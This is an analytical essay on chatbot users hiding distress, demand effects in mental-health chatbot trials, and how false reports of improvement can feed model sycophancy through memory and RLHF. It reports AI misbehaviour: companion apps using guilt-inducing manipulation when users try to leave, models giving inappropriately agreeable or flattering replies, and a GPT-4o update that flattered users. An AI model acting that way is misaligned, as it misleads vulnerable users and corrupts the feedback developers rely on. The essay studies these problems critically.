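People in close relationships with chatbots hold things back, though often for reasons other than pleasing or reassuring the chatbot. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people recruited mainly through Chinese social media. Most described their relationship with a chatbot as romantic, and 17 used ChatGPT. Some avoided certain topics to keep the relationship stable.

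One man wanted to discuss whether to quit his job, but the chatbot never seemed to understand what he needed. He compared it to "playing the lute to a cow" and asked it other career questions instead. Another participant worked out which sexual topics triggered the platform's restrictions and stopped raising them. Zhang and Xie attribute such avoidance largely to external constraints such as moderation. These users were protecting the relationship from the software's failures rather than sparing the chatbot's feelings.

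Avoiding a topic can make someone seem happier than they are. If a man stops mentioning the job that makes him miserable, his messages become more cheerful without his saying anything false. A company that measures the sentiment of users' messages, as Anthropic did, could count this as improvement. He might still answer honestly if asked directly about his mood, so a questionnaire should be less vulnerable to this problem.

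Users can also stop treating a chatbot as someone to protect. One participant used to refuse to correct or regenerate a chatbot's replies because doing so would have made the relationship feel less authentic. They later decided the experience was better when they regarded the chatbot as an AI rather than a living being.

### Obligations toward something that may not feel

If people hide distress from a chatbot because they think it has feelings, they should do so more often with companion chatbots than with general assistants. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Replika users rated their chatbot as more sentient, by about one standard deviation, and reported more love for it (6.6 against 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). Twenty-seven percent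 of Replika users thought that some AI was already sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users.

Replika users also reported more depression over the past week. The people most likely to think their chatbot has feelings may therefore have more distress to hide from it. But the survey compared people who had already chosen one chatbot or the other, so it can't show whether using Replika makes people think it has feelings.

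The researchers also interviewed 15 users of each chatbot, and some described obligations to it. One woman regularly backed up her chats with her Replika because, as the partner with a body, she could do things it couldn't do for itself. A ChatGPT user doubted that it was alive, yet said deleting the app would feel like "killing it." A man who called himself "married" to his Replika wasn't ready to care about its well-being as much as a human's.

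These users felt responsible for the chatbot's memory and continued existence, but a person can protect both and still tell the chatbot exactly how bad she feels.

One woman's experience shows more directly how being honest with a chatbot could hurt a user. She asked her Replika whether it should advise her to delete the app if it loved her unconditionally. It replied that it wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged it to forgive her. After an exchange like this, a user might hesitate to raise another doubt. But she also erased the mention of that conversation from its memory, which she couldn't have done with a person. Users who can undo an upsetting exchange this way have less reason to avoid one.

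Others in the same study found it easier to be honest with Replika than with people. A man who was tired of keeping up appearances said there were "no social masks" and that he could be completely honest. Another user liked being able to change the subject abruptly or say anything without Replika taking it personally. Replika is a companion app, where users should be most likely to hide distress to spare the chatbot.

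### Turning to a chatbot to avoid burdening people

Many users value a chatbot partly because they don't have to look after it. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions who used general chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for support. One was supporting his father through cancer treatment and talked to ChatGPT every day about his worry, because he didn't want to add to his father's burden. Another had friends but didn't want to lean on them. A third sometimes felt that a thought was too stupid to type, then reminded herself that "it's just AI."

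None of these people quite said that a chatbot cannot be burdened, but their choices make little sense unless they believed this. If the man had thought his distress would burden ChatGPT as it would his father, he would have gained much less by confiding in it. He had also withheld information from his therapist that he felt able to share with ChatGPT.

Some participants were also willing to reject the chatbot's help. One liked that he could tell it when advice wasn't what he needed and ask for something else. A woman said she never came away feeling more positive, only neutral. She told this to a human interviewer, though, and might have been kinder if the chatbot had asked.

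Seeing a chatbot as a friend didn't necessarily lead people to hide distress either. One man had told ChatGPT many times that he considered it a friend, and he valued that it would never lie to him or cheat him. He described what he got from the friendship and showed no sign of feeling that he owed ChatGPT good news in return.

This is good evidence against the idea that people generally protect chatbots from their distress, but weaker evidence about companion chatbots, which are more likely than general assistants to say that they are lonely or have missed the user. People may also underestimate how much they treat a chatbot as a companion. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behavior in their conversation logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Someone who says "it's just AI" in an interview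 might still soften bad news in a chat.

In other interviews, reported in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when they perceived empathy from a chatbot. One had talked to a chatbot at length about losing their father, and felt understood partly because it recalled their earlier conversations. If the chatbot had seemed upset by bad news, its memory might have made this person more careful about sharing it.

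Guilt and relief can also occur with the same kind of chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, found that some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. But the accounts it analyzed also described companions as support that didn't require managing another person's needs or reactions. A teenager could feel disloyal to the chatbot for going on a date and still tell it everything about the date.

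### Whether the bond is really attachment

Psychologists disagree about how far these relationships resemble human ones. In attachment theory, an attached person stays close to someone, suffers when separated from them, seeks comfort from them under stress (a "safe haven") and draws enough security from them to explore the world (a "secure base"). The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarizes a May 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs. Some of the evidence is thin. For example, the support for the claim that people keep a companion psychologically close includes a study of 14 Replika users.

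Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) take a more limited view in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, concluding that interactions with chatbots have some features of close relationships, including frequent and varied conversation and mutual influence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies on subjects such as attachment to AI and dependence on it, and rated the evidence from 16 as weaker and from six as moderate. Yan worked alone and without a complete record of the searches, so these ratings are only a rough guide. Strong affection for a chatbot is well documented, but attachment in the strict sense is not yet established.

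Using a chatbot as a safe haven means going to it when you feel bad, which should make people more candid, so this use would not show that people hide distress from chatbots. Users who hide distress to spare a chatbot are giving care rather than seeking it. De Freitas argues that companions also encourage users to give care, because they "appear to require" it as well as provide it. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotionally manipulative tactics when users signaled that they were about to leave. The tactics included making users feel guilty.

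*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale distinguishes emotional closeness from "normative regard," which means respect or moral consideration for the AI. It could help test whether users hide distress to protect a chatbot. If they do, hiding distress should be more strongly related to normative regard than to closeness.

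### What would make sparing more likely

Several features of a chatbot could make users more protective of it. The evidence for each is uneven, and most of it concerns guilt or disclosure rather than false reports of feeling better:

| Feature | Why it might lead to sparing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed needs | The user feels responsible for the chatbot | Users describe guilt in posts and interviews, but these studies did not test the effect on mood reports |
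| Memory | Bad news seems to stay with the chatbot | Not tested for sparing here; one grieving user felt understood when a chatbot remembered |
| A name | The chatbot seems more like a particular someone | Partly tested: people wrote more to "Sam" than to "Chatbot D12," but the researchers had also introduced Sam as human |
| A long shared history | The user has more to lose | Partly tested: people felt less judged by a chatbot presented as a stranger than by one presented as familiar |
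| A disappointed reply to bad news | Honesty appears to have done harm | Not tested in these studies; the woman whose Replika asked for a vacation is a single case |

In Laura Vardoulakis's study, patients became more guarded over time only with the virtual human, so a long history with a chatbot may matter more when it seems human.

The needs a chatbot expresses are the best-supported factor, and developers can control them directly. But developers don't always try to make a chatbot seem less needy. The science reporter David Adam told Science Friday that, to create empathy, developers have programmed some companions to say they have depression or anxiety. A depressed user might find it easier to open up to such a companion, or might hold back because it seems to have enough problems already.

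## Demand characteristics in trials of mental health chatbots

Like people who use a chatbot at home, participants in a clinical trial may want to please the chatbot or get away from it, but they may also want to help the researchers, who have usually explained what the chatbot is for. Participants nearly always know whether they have the chatbot, and they score their own symptoms. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* quotes Orne's later definition of demand characteristics, which covers "mutual expectations" as well as cues. In these trials, participants and researchers usually both hope for improvement.

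By contrast, people on a waitlist, who get the chatbot only when the trial ends, have a reason to overstate their distress, as people waiting for help at a clinic do.

Neither random assignment nor a larger sample removes a bias that differs between the groups, and here the two cues shift scores in opposite directions. Suppose the chatbot has no effect and both groups' true average PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 12. At the end, chatbot users each report one point less than their true score, and waitlisted people each report one point more. The reported averages are 11 and 13, so the chatbot appears to have a two-point benefit. If scores vary as much as in Wang and colleagues' sample, that is 0.38 standard deviations, close to the average effect in some recent meta-analyses of chatbots.

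### Who asked, and what the comparison was

These conditions vary considerably between trials. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) tested Woebot, a largely scripted chatbot, on students. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which runs on a language model, on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. In Hong Kong, *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten scripted chatbots that covered topics such as stress and loneliness.

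The other two trials were smaller. In *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases*, MacNeill, Doucet and Luke (2024) gave Wysa to Canadians with arthritis or diabetes. In *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children* (Zhang, Leung and colleagues, 2026), 19 mothers of autistic children did exercises with Allie, a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

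| Trial | Participants | Compared with | How they answered | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues (Woebot) | 70 students, 2 weeks | An e-book on depression | Online questionnaires collected by Stanford | 0.44 standard deviations |
| Heinz and colleagues (Therabot) | 210 adults, 4 weeks plus 4 of follow-up | Waitlist | Self-report questionnaires | 3.5 points, about 0.58 standard deviations |
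| Tong and colleagues (ten chatbots) | 285 adults, 10 days | Waitlist | Alone, on an online survey site | 0.5 points, 0.09 standard deviations (not significant) |
| MacNeill and colleagues (Wysa) | 68 adults, 4 weeks | No treatment | Anonymous online surveys, through emailed links | 3.1 points, about 0.5 standard deviations |
| Zhang and colleagues (Allie) | 19 mothers, 2 weeks | Nobody | Self-report questionnaires | A fall of about 0.5 points (not significant) |

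The standardized figures for Therabot and Wysa are only roughly comparable, because the difference between groups was divided by the spread of score changes for Therabot and by the spread of starting scores for Wysa.

In the Woebot, Hong Kong and Wysa trials, participants received the questionnaires separately from the chatbot. Woebot asked users how they felt at the start of each conversation and answered good news with "Yay, always good to hear that!", but Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not use those answers to judge whether the chatbot worked. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Woebot Labs, the company behind the chatbot, though Stanford collected the outcome data.

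Tong and colleagues describe their trial as "assessor-blinded," which usually means that whoever rates the outcome doesn't know which group a person is in. Here the researchers didn't know, but the participants, who rated themselves, knew whether they had used the chatbots for ten days.

The Wysa trial avoided the usual waitlist cue because MacNeill and colleagues told the comparison group only that the study involved chronic diseases and mental health, so these people didn't know there was an app to wait for. Their average PHQ-9 score barely changed, from 7.82 to 7.56, while the Wysa group's fell from 8.65 to 5.26. But the Wysa group received several cues. The lead researcher had explained the study to them by phone, they got weekly reminders about the app, and the last round of questionnaires asked what they liked and disliked about it. Anonymous surveys may have eased their worry about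 looking unwell while leaving them just as keen for the app to succeed.

Therabot's users had more reason to be loyal. The researchers prompted them daily for four weeks, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct its replies, so some users may have realized that people could read their messages.

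Therabot's waitlist group also reported improvement, however. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, their depression scores fell by an average of 2.63 points after four weeks and 4.22 after eight, compared with 6.13 and 7.93 in the Therabot group. If waitlisted people were exaggerating their symptoms, they weren't doing it enough to hide their improvement. The gap between the groups also lasted after the daily prompts stopped, which a single polite answer at the end of treatment would not explain. But users still had access to Therabot and the waitlist group was still waiting, so both groups still had whatever reasons they'd had to distort their answers.

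Dropout can also make a chatbot look better or worse without anyone giving a false answer, because disappointed users who leave can't lower their group's average. In the Woebot trial, 31% of the e-book group provided no final data, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. In the Hong Kong trial, the chatbot group lost more people by the one-month follow-up, 27% compared with 9%, and those who left had started out more depressed.

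### Why only some scores improve

A participant who wants to show that a chatbot worked has little reason to report less depression but not less anxiety, especially if the chatbot is meant to help with both. Yet this is roughly what happened in the Woebot trial, where students who used the chatbot finished with lower depression scores than the e-book group but did not differ significantly from it in anxiety or in positive or negative mood. People who used Wysa reported less depression and anxiety but no less stress.

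Results are similarly uneven across trials. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression but only 0.03 for anxiety. They suggest this is because the chatbots rarely used exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Only one of the ten trials included it. This explains the difference better than politeness, which should have lowered reported symptoms of both conditions.

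Participants could still adjust their answers to fit the outcome they think the study is about. The mothers who used Allie reported a rise in well-being of 13.26 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.52 standard deviations. Their depression, stress and quality of life did not change significantly. Allie's exercises, such as identifying personal strengths and writing a gratitude letter, were about positive feelings, so the well-being questionnaire matched them most closely. The researchers had also invited parents from one of their earlier studies, who may have wanted to help them again.

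But positive exercises may improve well-being more than they relieve depression. The rise could also have little to do with Allie or masking. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 24 points to a gain of 72, though most were small, and there was no comparison group to account for natural recovery. With five outcomes tested, a single result at P = .02 is not strong evidence.

In the Hong Kong trial, the groups differed most in how likely people said they were to use online self-help in the coming week. After ten days, the difference was 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for depression. Some people may have said they intended to use it just to be encouraging, but those on the waitlist also had little reason to plan on using chatbots they couldn't open. A month after the trial started, the difference had mostly disappeared.

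The depression result in that trial also limits how much masking could have occurred. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.7-point advantage for the chatbot group to a 0.7-point disadvantage, so unless the chatbots made people worse, masking probably increased by at most about 1.7 points more in that group than in the waitlist group. Most participants had only mild symptoms, though, so they had little distress to hide.

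The individual PHQ-9 items in the Woebot trial are harder to interpret. Students who used Woebot improved most on the item about moving slowly or being restless, where the change was 2.09 standard deviations, compared with only 0.14 on the item about feeling down. Someone trying to look happier would probably change their answer about feeling down first. But such a large change in one item is strange, so I would not base an argument for or against masking on it.

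### What comparisons with a waitlist can reveal

Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing Therabot with an active control (another treatment or activity), and so does *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review. Treatments usually look better against a waitlist than against an active control. In *Art therapy for depression*, for example, the average benefit was 0.63 standard deviations compared with no intervention, but 0.30 compared with controls such as attention or other interventions.

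It is tempting to treat the difference of 0.33 as the amount by which people exaggerated to please the researchers. But some of it may be real improvement. Call true improvement T and the growth in masking M, and use c for the chatbot group, a for the active control and w for the waitlist. Leaving out noise:

effect against waitlist = (T_c − T_w) + (M_c − M_w)

effect against active control = (T_c − T_a) + (M_c − M_a)

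Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

gap = (T_a − T_w) + (M_a − M_w)

Subtracting a chatbot's effect against an active control from its effect against a waiting list cancels out everything about the chatbot group. The remaining gap is the active control's real benefit over waiting, plus any extra masking in the active control group. A weekly phone call that cheers people up therefore widens the gap even if nobody masks, while heavy masking by chatbot users doesn't change it.

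Expectations can affect both T and M. A woman who believes that a chatbot will help may worry less and sleep better because of that belief. This is a placebo effect, but the improvement is real. Another woman with the same belief may sleep as badly as before but get the same score because she remembers the past two weeks more favorably when she fills in the form.

The calculation also assumes that the trials used similar chatbots and participants, which meta-analyses can rarely ensure. Recent meta-analyses of chatbots don't clearly show the usual gap between results against active and passive controls. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) covers 29 trials, 27 of which contributed to its main depression estimate. The average benefit for depression was 0.60 standard deviations against active controls and 0.49 against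 passive ones, such as waitlists. For anxiety, it was 0.18 against active controls and 0.28 against passive ones. Neither difference was significant.

Yuan and colleagues found the reverse of the usual pattern. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.53 standard deviations compared with books, 0.19 compared with waitlists and 0.09 compared with usual care. Taken literally, these results mean that people given a book reported less improvement than people given nothing. One possible explanation is that students who hoped for a chatbot may have been disappointed to get an e-book. But the trials also differed in other ways. Four of the five that used books tested students or other young people, and 487 of the 814 people in the waitlist comparisons came from one trial in Malawi, which found a benefit of only 0.07.

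*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025) found that chatbots that generate their own replies had an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations across 14 trials. The benefit was 0.20 larger in trials with passive controls, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.07 after adjustment for other trial features.

A chatbot's purpose made more difference. Chatbots designed for social interaction had an average effect of about 0.77, while those designed for tasks had almost none. Users may have been more likely to overstate their improvement to please a sociable chatbot, or sociable chatbots may have helped more. The task-oriented group also included chatbots that taught English or explained medical procedures, which would have been less likely to relieve distress.

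Other recent averages are similar. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (2025) gives 0.29 for the effect of scripted chatbots on depression compared with no treatment. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025) gives 0.35 for distress among adolescents and young adults. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) gives 0.46 for depression, but with a confidence interval that includes zero. Leaving out the 2017 Woebot trial made the remaining results much more consistent. None of these averages separates true improvement from masking.

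Comparing two chatbots can give both groups in a trial similar motives to report improvement. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) describes a two-week trial in which 160 adults used one of two versions of Woebot, with or without generative AI. The trial was double-blind, so participants weren't supposed to know which version they had. Both groups had a similar reason to please Woebot or its makers, so any exaggerated improvement should mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. But without a group that had no chatbot, the trial could not show whether either version was better than using no chatbot.

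In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. If a therapy chatbot does better than ChatGPT in such a trial, attention from a chatbot can't fully explain the difference, but users may still expect more from a chatbot built for therapy.

### How large demand effects usually are

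Even a small demand effect could explain a substantial part of the benefits in these trials. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). A shift of that size in the chatbot group alone would equal the entire benefit that Yuan and colleagues found against waitlists, about half of Woebot's benefit over the e-book, and just over a third of Therabot's over its waitlist. If waitlisted people also shifted their answers by 0.21 in the opposite direction, the false benefit would be 0.42.

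Recent online experiments suggest that even 0.21 may be too high. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues told some participants the hypothesis and told others nothing. The 2,254 people, recruited through the survey site Prolific, took part in a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Learning the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about what the study was testing, but not their behavior, judgments or attitudes. Woodley and colleagues argue that earlier studies had found consistent demand effects only in small groups of students who took part in person and received obvious cues.

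Most chatbot trials also collect answers online, which makes this result reassuring. But the Prolific participants had no history with the researchers and hadn't asked them for help. People in chatbot trials have often used the product for weeks, may feel grateful for it, and have a personal reason to hope it worked. Those weeks also give them more opportunity to convince themselves that they are better. Describing one's mood over the past two weeks also leaves more room for interpretation than deciding how much money to give away.

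Neither kind of experiment measured the difference in masking between people given a chatbot and people on a waitlist. The general estimates make a false benefit of one or two PHQ-9 points plausible, but they can't show how large it was in any particular trial.

### Questionnaires away from the chatbot and other outcomes

Keeping the questionnaire separate from the chatbot should reduce politeness toward the chatbot, as switching computers did in the original Stanford experiment. The Woebot and Wysa trials kept the two separate, and their depression results still favored the chatbot. But the researchers who sent the questionnaires had also supplied the chatbot, so participants who wanted the study to succeed still had a reason to report improvement.

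Most trials can't hide which treatment people received. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability* rated 16 of its 29 trials as having a high risk of bias because participants or staff knew. The average benefit for depression was smaller in trials with a high overall risk of bias (0.59 standard deviations) than in low-risk trials (0.78), the opposite of what we would expect if inadequate blinding had exaggerated the results. This is only modest evidence against a large bias, because just four trials were low-risk and the rating also covers problems other than blinding.

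Yuan and colleagues cite psychotherapy research in which self-report did not necessarily exaggerate the benefits. They think poor blinding could inflate some results, but that nobody can yet tell how much it does so in chatbot trials, or even whether the overall bias overstates or understates the benefits.

All five trials described here relied on participants' own answers for their clinical outcomes. A stronger test would have clinicians rate participants without knowing who had used the chatbot, but no chatbot trial seems to have done this to check for masking. It would not remove the problem entirely, since people also hide distress from clinicians.

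Behavior can provide a check that doesn't depend on what people say about their mood. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* mentions a study in which an AI support system improved patients' attendance as well as their treatment outcomes. Polite answers on a questionnaire can't raise an attendance record, though a patient can attend every appointment and still feel just as bad.

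## How user masking and model flattery reinforce each other

Most trials test a chatbot that stays the same until the trial ends. In ordinary use, a chatbot's next reply depends on what the user has just written, and its developers may later train it on users' reactions. A user who falsely reports feeling better can therefore change the help the chatbot gives, as well as the record of whether that help worked.

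False reports of improvement could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user or rater rather than what is true or useful. A rater is a person or model that scores a chatbot's replies so that developers can train or compare models. A more sycophantic model might then draw more false reports from users. This cycle could happen within one conversation or, more slowly, through training.

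### One polite answer in a conversation

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he dreads going to work:

1. The chatbot reassures him that he is stronger than he thinks and that things will get better.
2. He doesn't find this much use, but it was kind, so he writes "thanks, that helps."
3. The chatbot congratulates him on his progress and stops asking about work.
4. He still dreads Monday, but to say so he would now have to take back his thanks.

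Taking back a false answer can be harder than answering honestly in the first place. For example, honesty at step 2 might have taken him 3 units of effort and awkwardness, when further help was worth an expected 4. He should have been honest, but he answered out of habit. If contradicting himself after the congratulations adds 2 units, honesty now takes 5, which is more than the help is worth, so he has a reason to leave the false answer alone. No one seems to have measured how often users take back a false "better," so this step is an inference.

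The chatbot in this example isn't necessarily being sycophantic. People usually know best how they feel, and a chatbot that disputed every "that helps" would be tiresome. Its congratulations would be sycophantic if it had ignored signs that he felt no better, such as a string of one-word answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The researchers wrote 3,298 test messages, many containing false or doubtful claims, and sent them to 14 models. The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it. A firm "I'm fine now, thanks" also discourages further questions, so models might accept it for the same reason.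 But the researchers were not studying hidden distress, and a model that accepts a weak argument may still detect that someone sounds miserable.

### When the next conversation starts from "improving"

Many chatbots save notes about a user between conversations. If the chatbot has noted that the man's dread of work is improving, it might open the next conversation with "Last time you were feeling better about work. Is that still going well?" The wording encourages him to say yes. An honest reply would also contradict what he said last week, so taking it back is still hard in the new conversation.

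*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2025 study by Jain, Park and colleagues at Penn State and MIT, tested whether this kind of context makes models more agreeable. The researchers had 38 American college students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

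The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile of the student that software had extracted from that history:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
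| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may matter more than the profile's contents. Unrelated conversations also made three of the models 5 to 15 points more agreeable, so some of the increase did not come from knowing the user.

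Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in their 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase appeared in every model, ranging from 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Many unrelated math and science questions slightly reduced agreement, unlike the unrelated conversations in the earlier study, so length alone probably isn't the cause.

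Both groups tested whether a model would tell users they were wrong, but neither put "feeling better" in a profile to see whether the model would stop checking. Their results make it plausible that a false report carries over to the next conversation, but the results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that it doesn't have to. Developers have released newer models since.

Memory could also work against masking. A chatbot that remembers that the man dreaded Monday on three earlier Sundays has reason to doubt his "I'm fine" on the fourth.

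### How one false statement counts twice in training

The second loop runs through training. OpenAI describes the usual process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A model writes several responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them with reward signals and updates the model to make the higher-rated kind more likely. The rewards can reflect correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply.

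A false "I feel better now" can enter this process twice. The user may thank the chatbot or tap a thumbs-up, which the developer can turn into a reward. A rater who later reads the conversation may also give the reply before that statement a high score. Because the user's thanks and the rater's score both rest on the same false statement, neither independently confirms the other.

Suppose a developer compares two styles of reply in 100 conversations each. In the probing style, the chatbot asks what is wrong and keeps asking when an answer is vague. In the reassuring style, it comforts and praises. For simplicity, everyone who is truly helped says so:

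| | Probing style | Reassuring style |
|---|---|---|
| Truly helped | 50 | 35 |
| Not helped | 50 | 65 |
| Not helped, but say "better" | 10 | 39 |
| Total who say "better" | 60 | 74 |

The reassuring style helps 15 fewer people than the probing style but gets 14 more reports of success, so training on reports would favor it. Only 47% of its reports are true, compared with 83% for the probing style.

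The ranking flips because users mask more after reassurance than after probing. Of the people who weren't helped, 20% say "better" after probing and 60% after reassurance. If the rate were the same for both styles, probing would get more reports of improvement, by 60 to 48 at a 20% rate and by 80 to 74 at a 60% rate. Masking at equal rates narrows the gap but can't reverse it. With probing at 20%, reassurance gets more reports only if its rate is above about 38%.

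Users may be more likely to mask after reassurance than after probing. People tend to be polite to a computer that has been polite to them, and it is harder to tell a chatbot that its praise didn't help than to answer its repeated questions honestly. But probing could also backfire, since a user who is tired of questions may say "better" to make them stop. A developer would have to measure which style draws more false answers.

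Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far a small difference in reward can shift a model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgments of replies.) In the idealized case they analyze, training changes the probability of giving reply y to prompt x as follows:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β·r)

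Here r is the reward for that reply, and β is how strongly the developer trains the model toward reward rather than keeping it close to how it started. Suppose a model begins by using both styles equally, and the reward is each style's share of "better" reports. After training, the ratio of reassuring to probing replies is e^(β × 0.14), so 80% of replies are reassuring at β = 10 and 98.5% at β = 30. If the developer could reward true help instead, only 18% would be reassuring at β = 10.

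The size of the shift also depends on how varied the model's behavior was before training. If a model almost never offers empty reassurance, there is little of it for training to reward, so the model changes less.

Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments with several models and datasets. Rewards often favored agreement, and the models drifted toward it. Their analysis concerns users who believe something false, such as the result of a mistaken calculation. A false "I feel better" is different because the user knows it is false and the rater doesn't.

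### Do raters and users reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. The researchers examined part of a large public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They described each pair by 23 features and used these to predict which reply people preferred. Other things being equal, people favored replies that matched the user's beliefs.

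Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since shown that this preference is weak and depends on who does the rating. In three datasets, they measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries. The two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was right, for instance when the user had stated a true fact.

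But the datasets differed sharply on bad moral or personal claims. Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. A statement about one's own mood is closest to what the researchers call unverifiable claims, which outsiders can't check. When such claims concerned users' own actions or work, the preference for the more agreeable reply was about 8 points in the first two datasets and slightly negative in the third. If raters treat "I feel better now" the same way, they would only slightly favor replies that accept it, though heavy training could turn that small preference into a large shift in the model's behavior.

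Developers now often use models to rate replies, and they have to tell those models what a good reply is. In the same study, the researchers had a model write scoring instructions for 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded replies that "validate" users' views. Those for "user-centricity" said to "treat the user as the authority on their own situation." That is sensible advice about feelings, but it would also lead a rater to believe every user who says "I'm fine."

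The researchers then trained a small model on each set of instructions, and on an opposite set that played the value down. Inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points higher with the original instructions than with the opposite ones after 10 training steps, 1.7 points after 500 and 3 points after 1,000, and the gap was still widening when training stopped. "Supportiveness" had the largest effect, at 6 points. With 20 values picked at random, agreement rose for some and fell for others, so asking for a good quality doesn't always produce flattery.

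Users seem to like agreement more consistently than raters do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the other half talked to one that didn't.

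People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot, which took their side, became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in both the live chat and one of the other experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right they felt.

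A developer who relies on these ratings could choose the less useful chatbot even if every user answers honestly, and masking would add to that bias. The ratings themselves aren't evidence of masking, because participants may sincerely have thought the flattering advice was better, and nobody asked them to report distress before and after.

### What happened when developers trained on users' reactions

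On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

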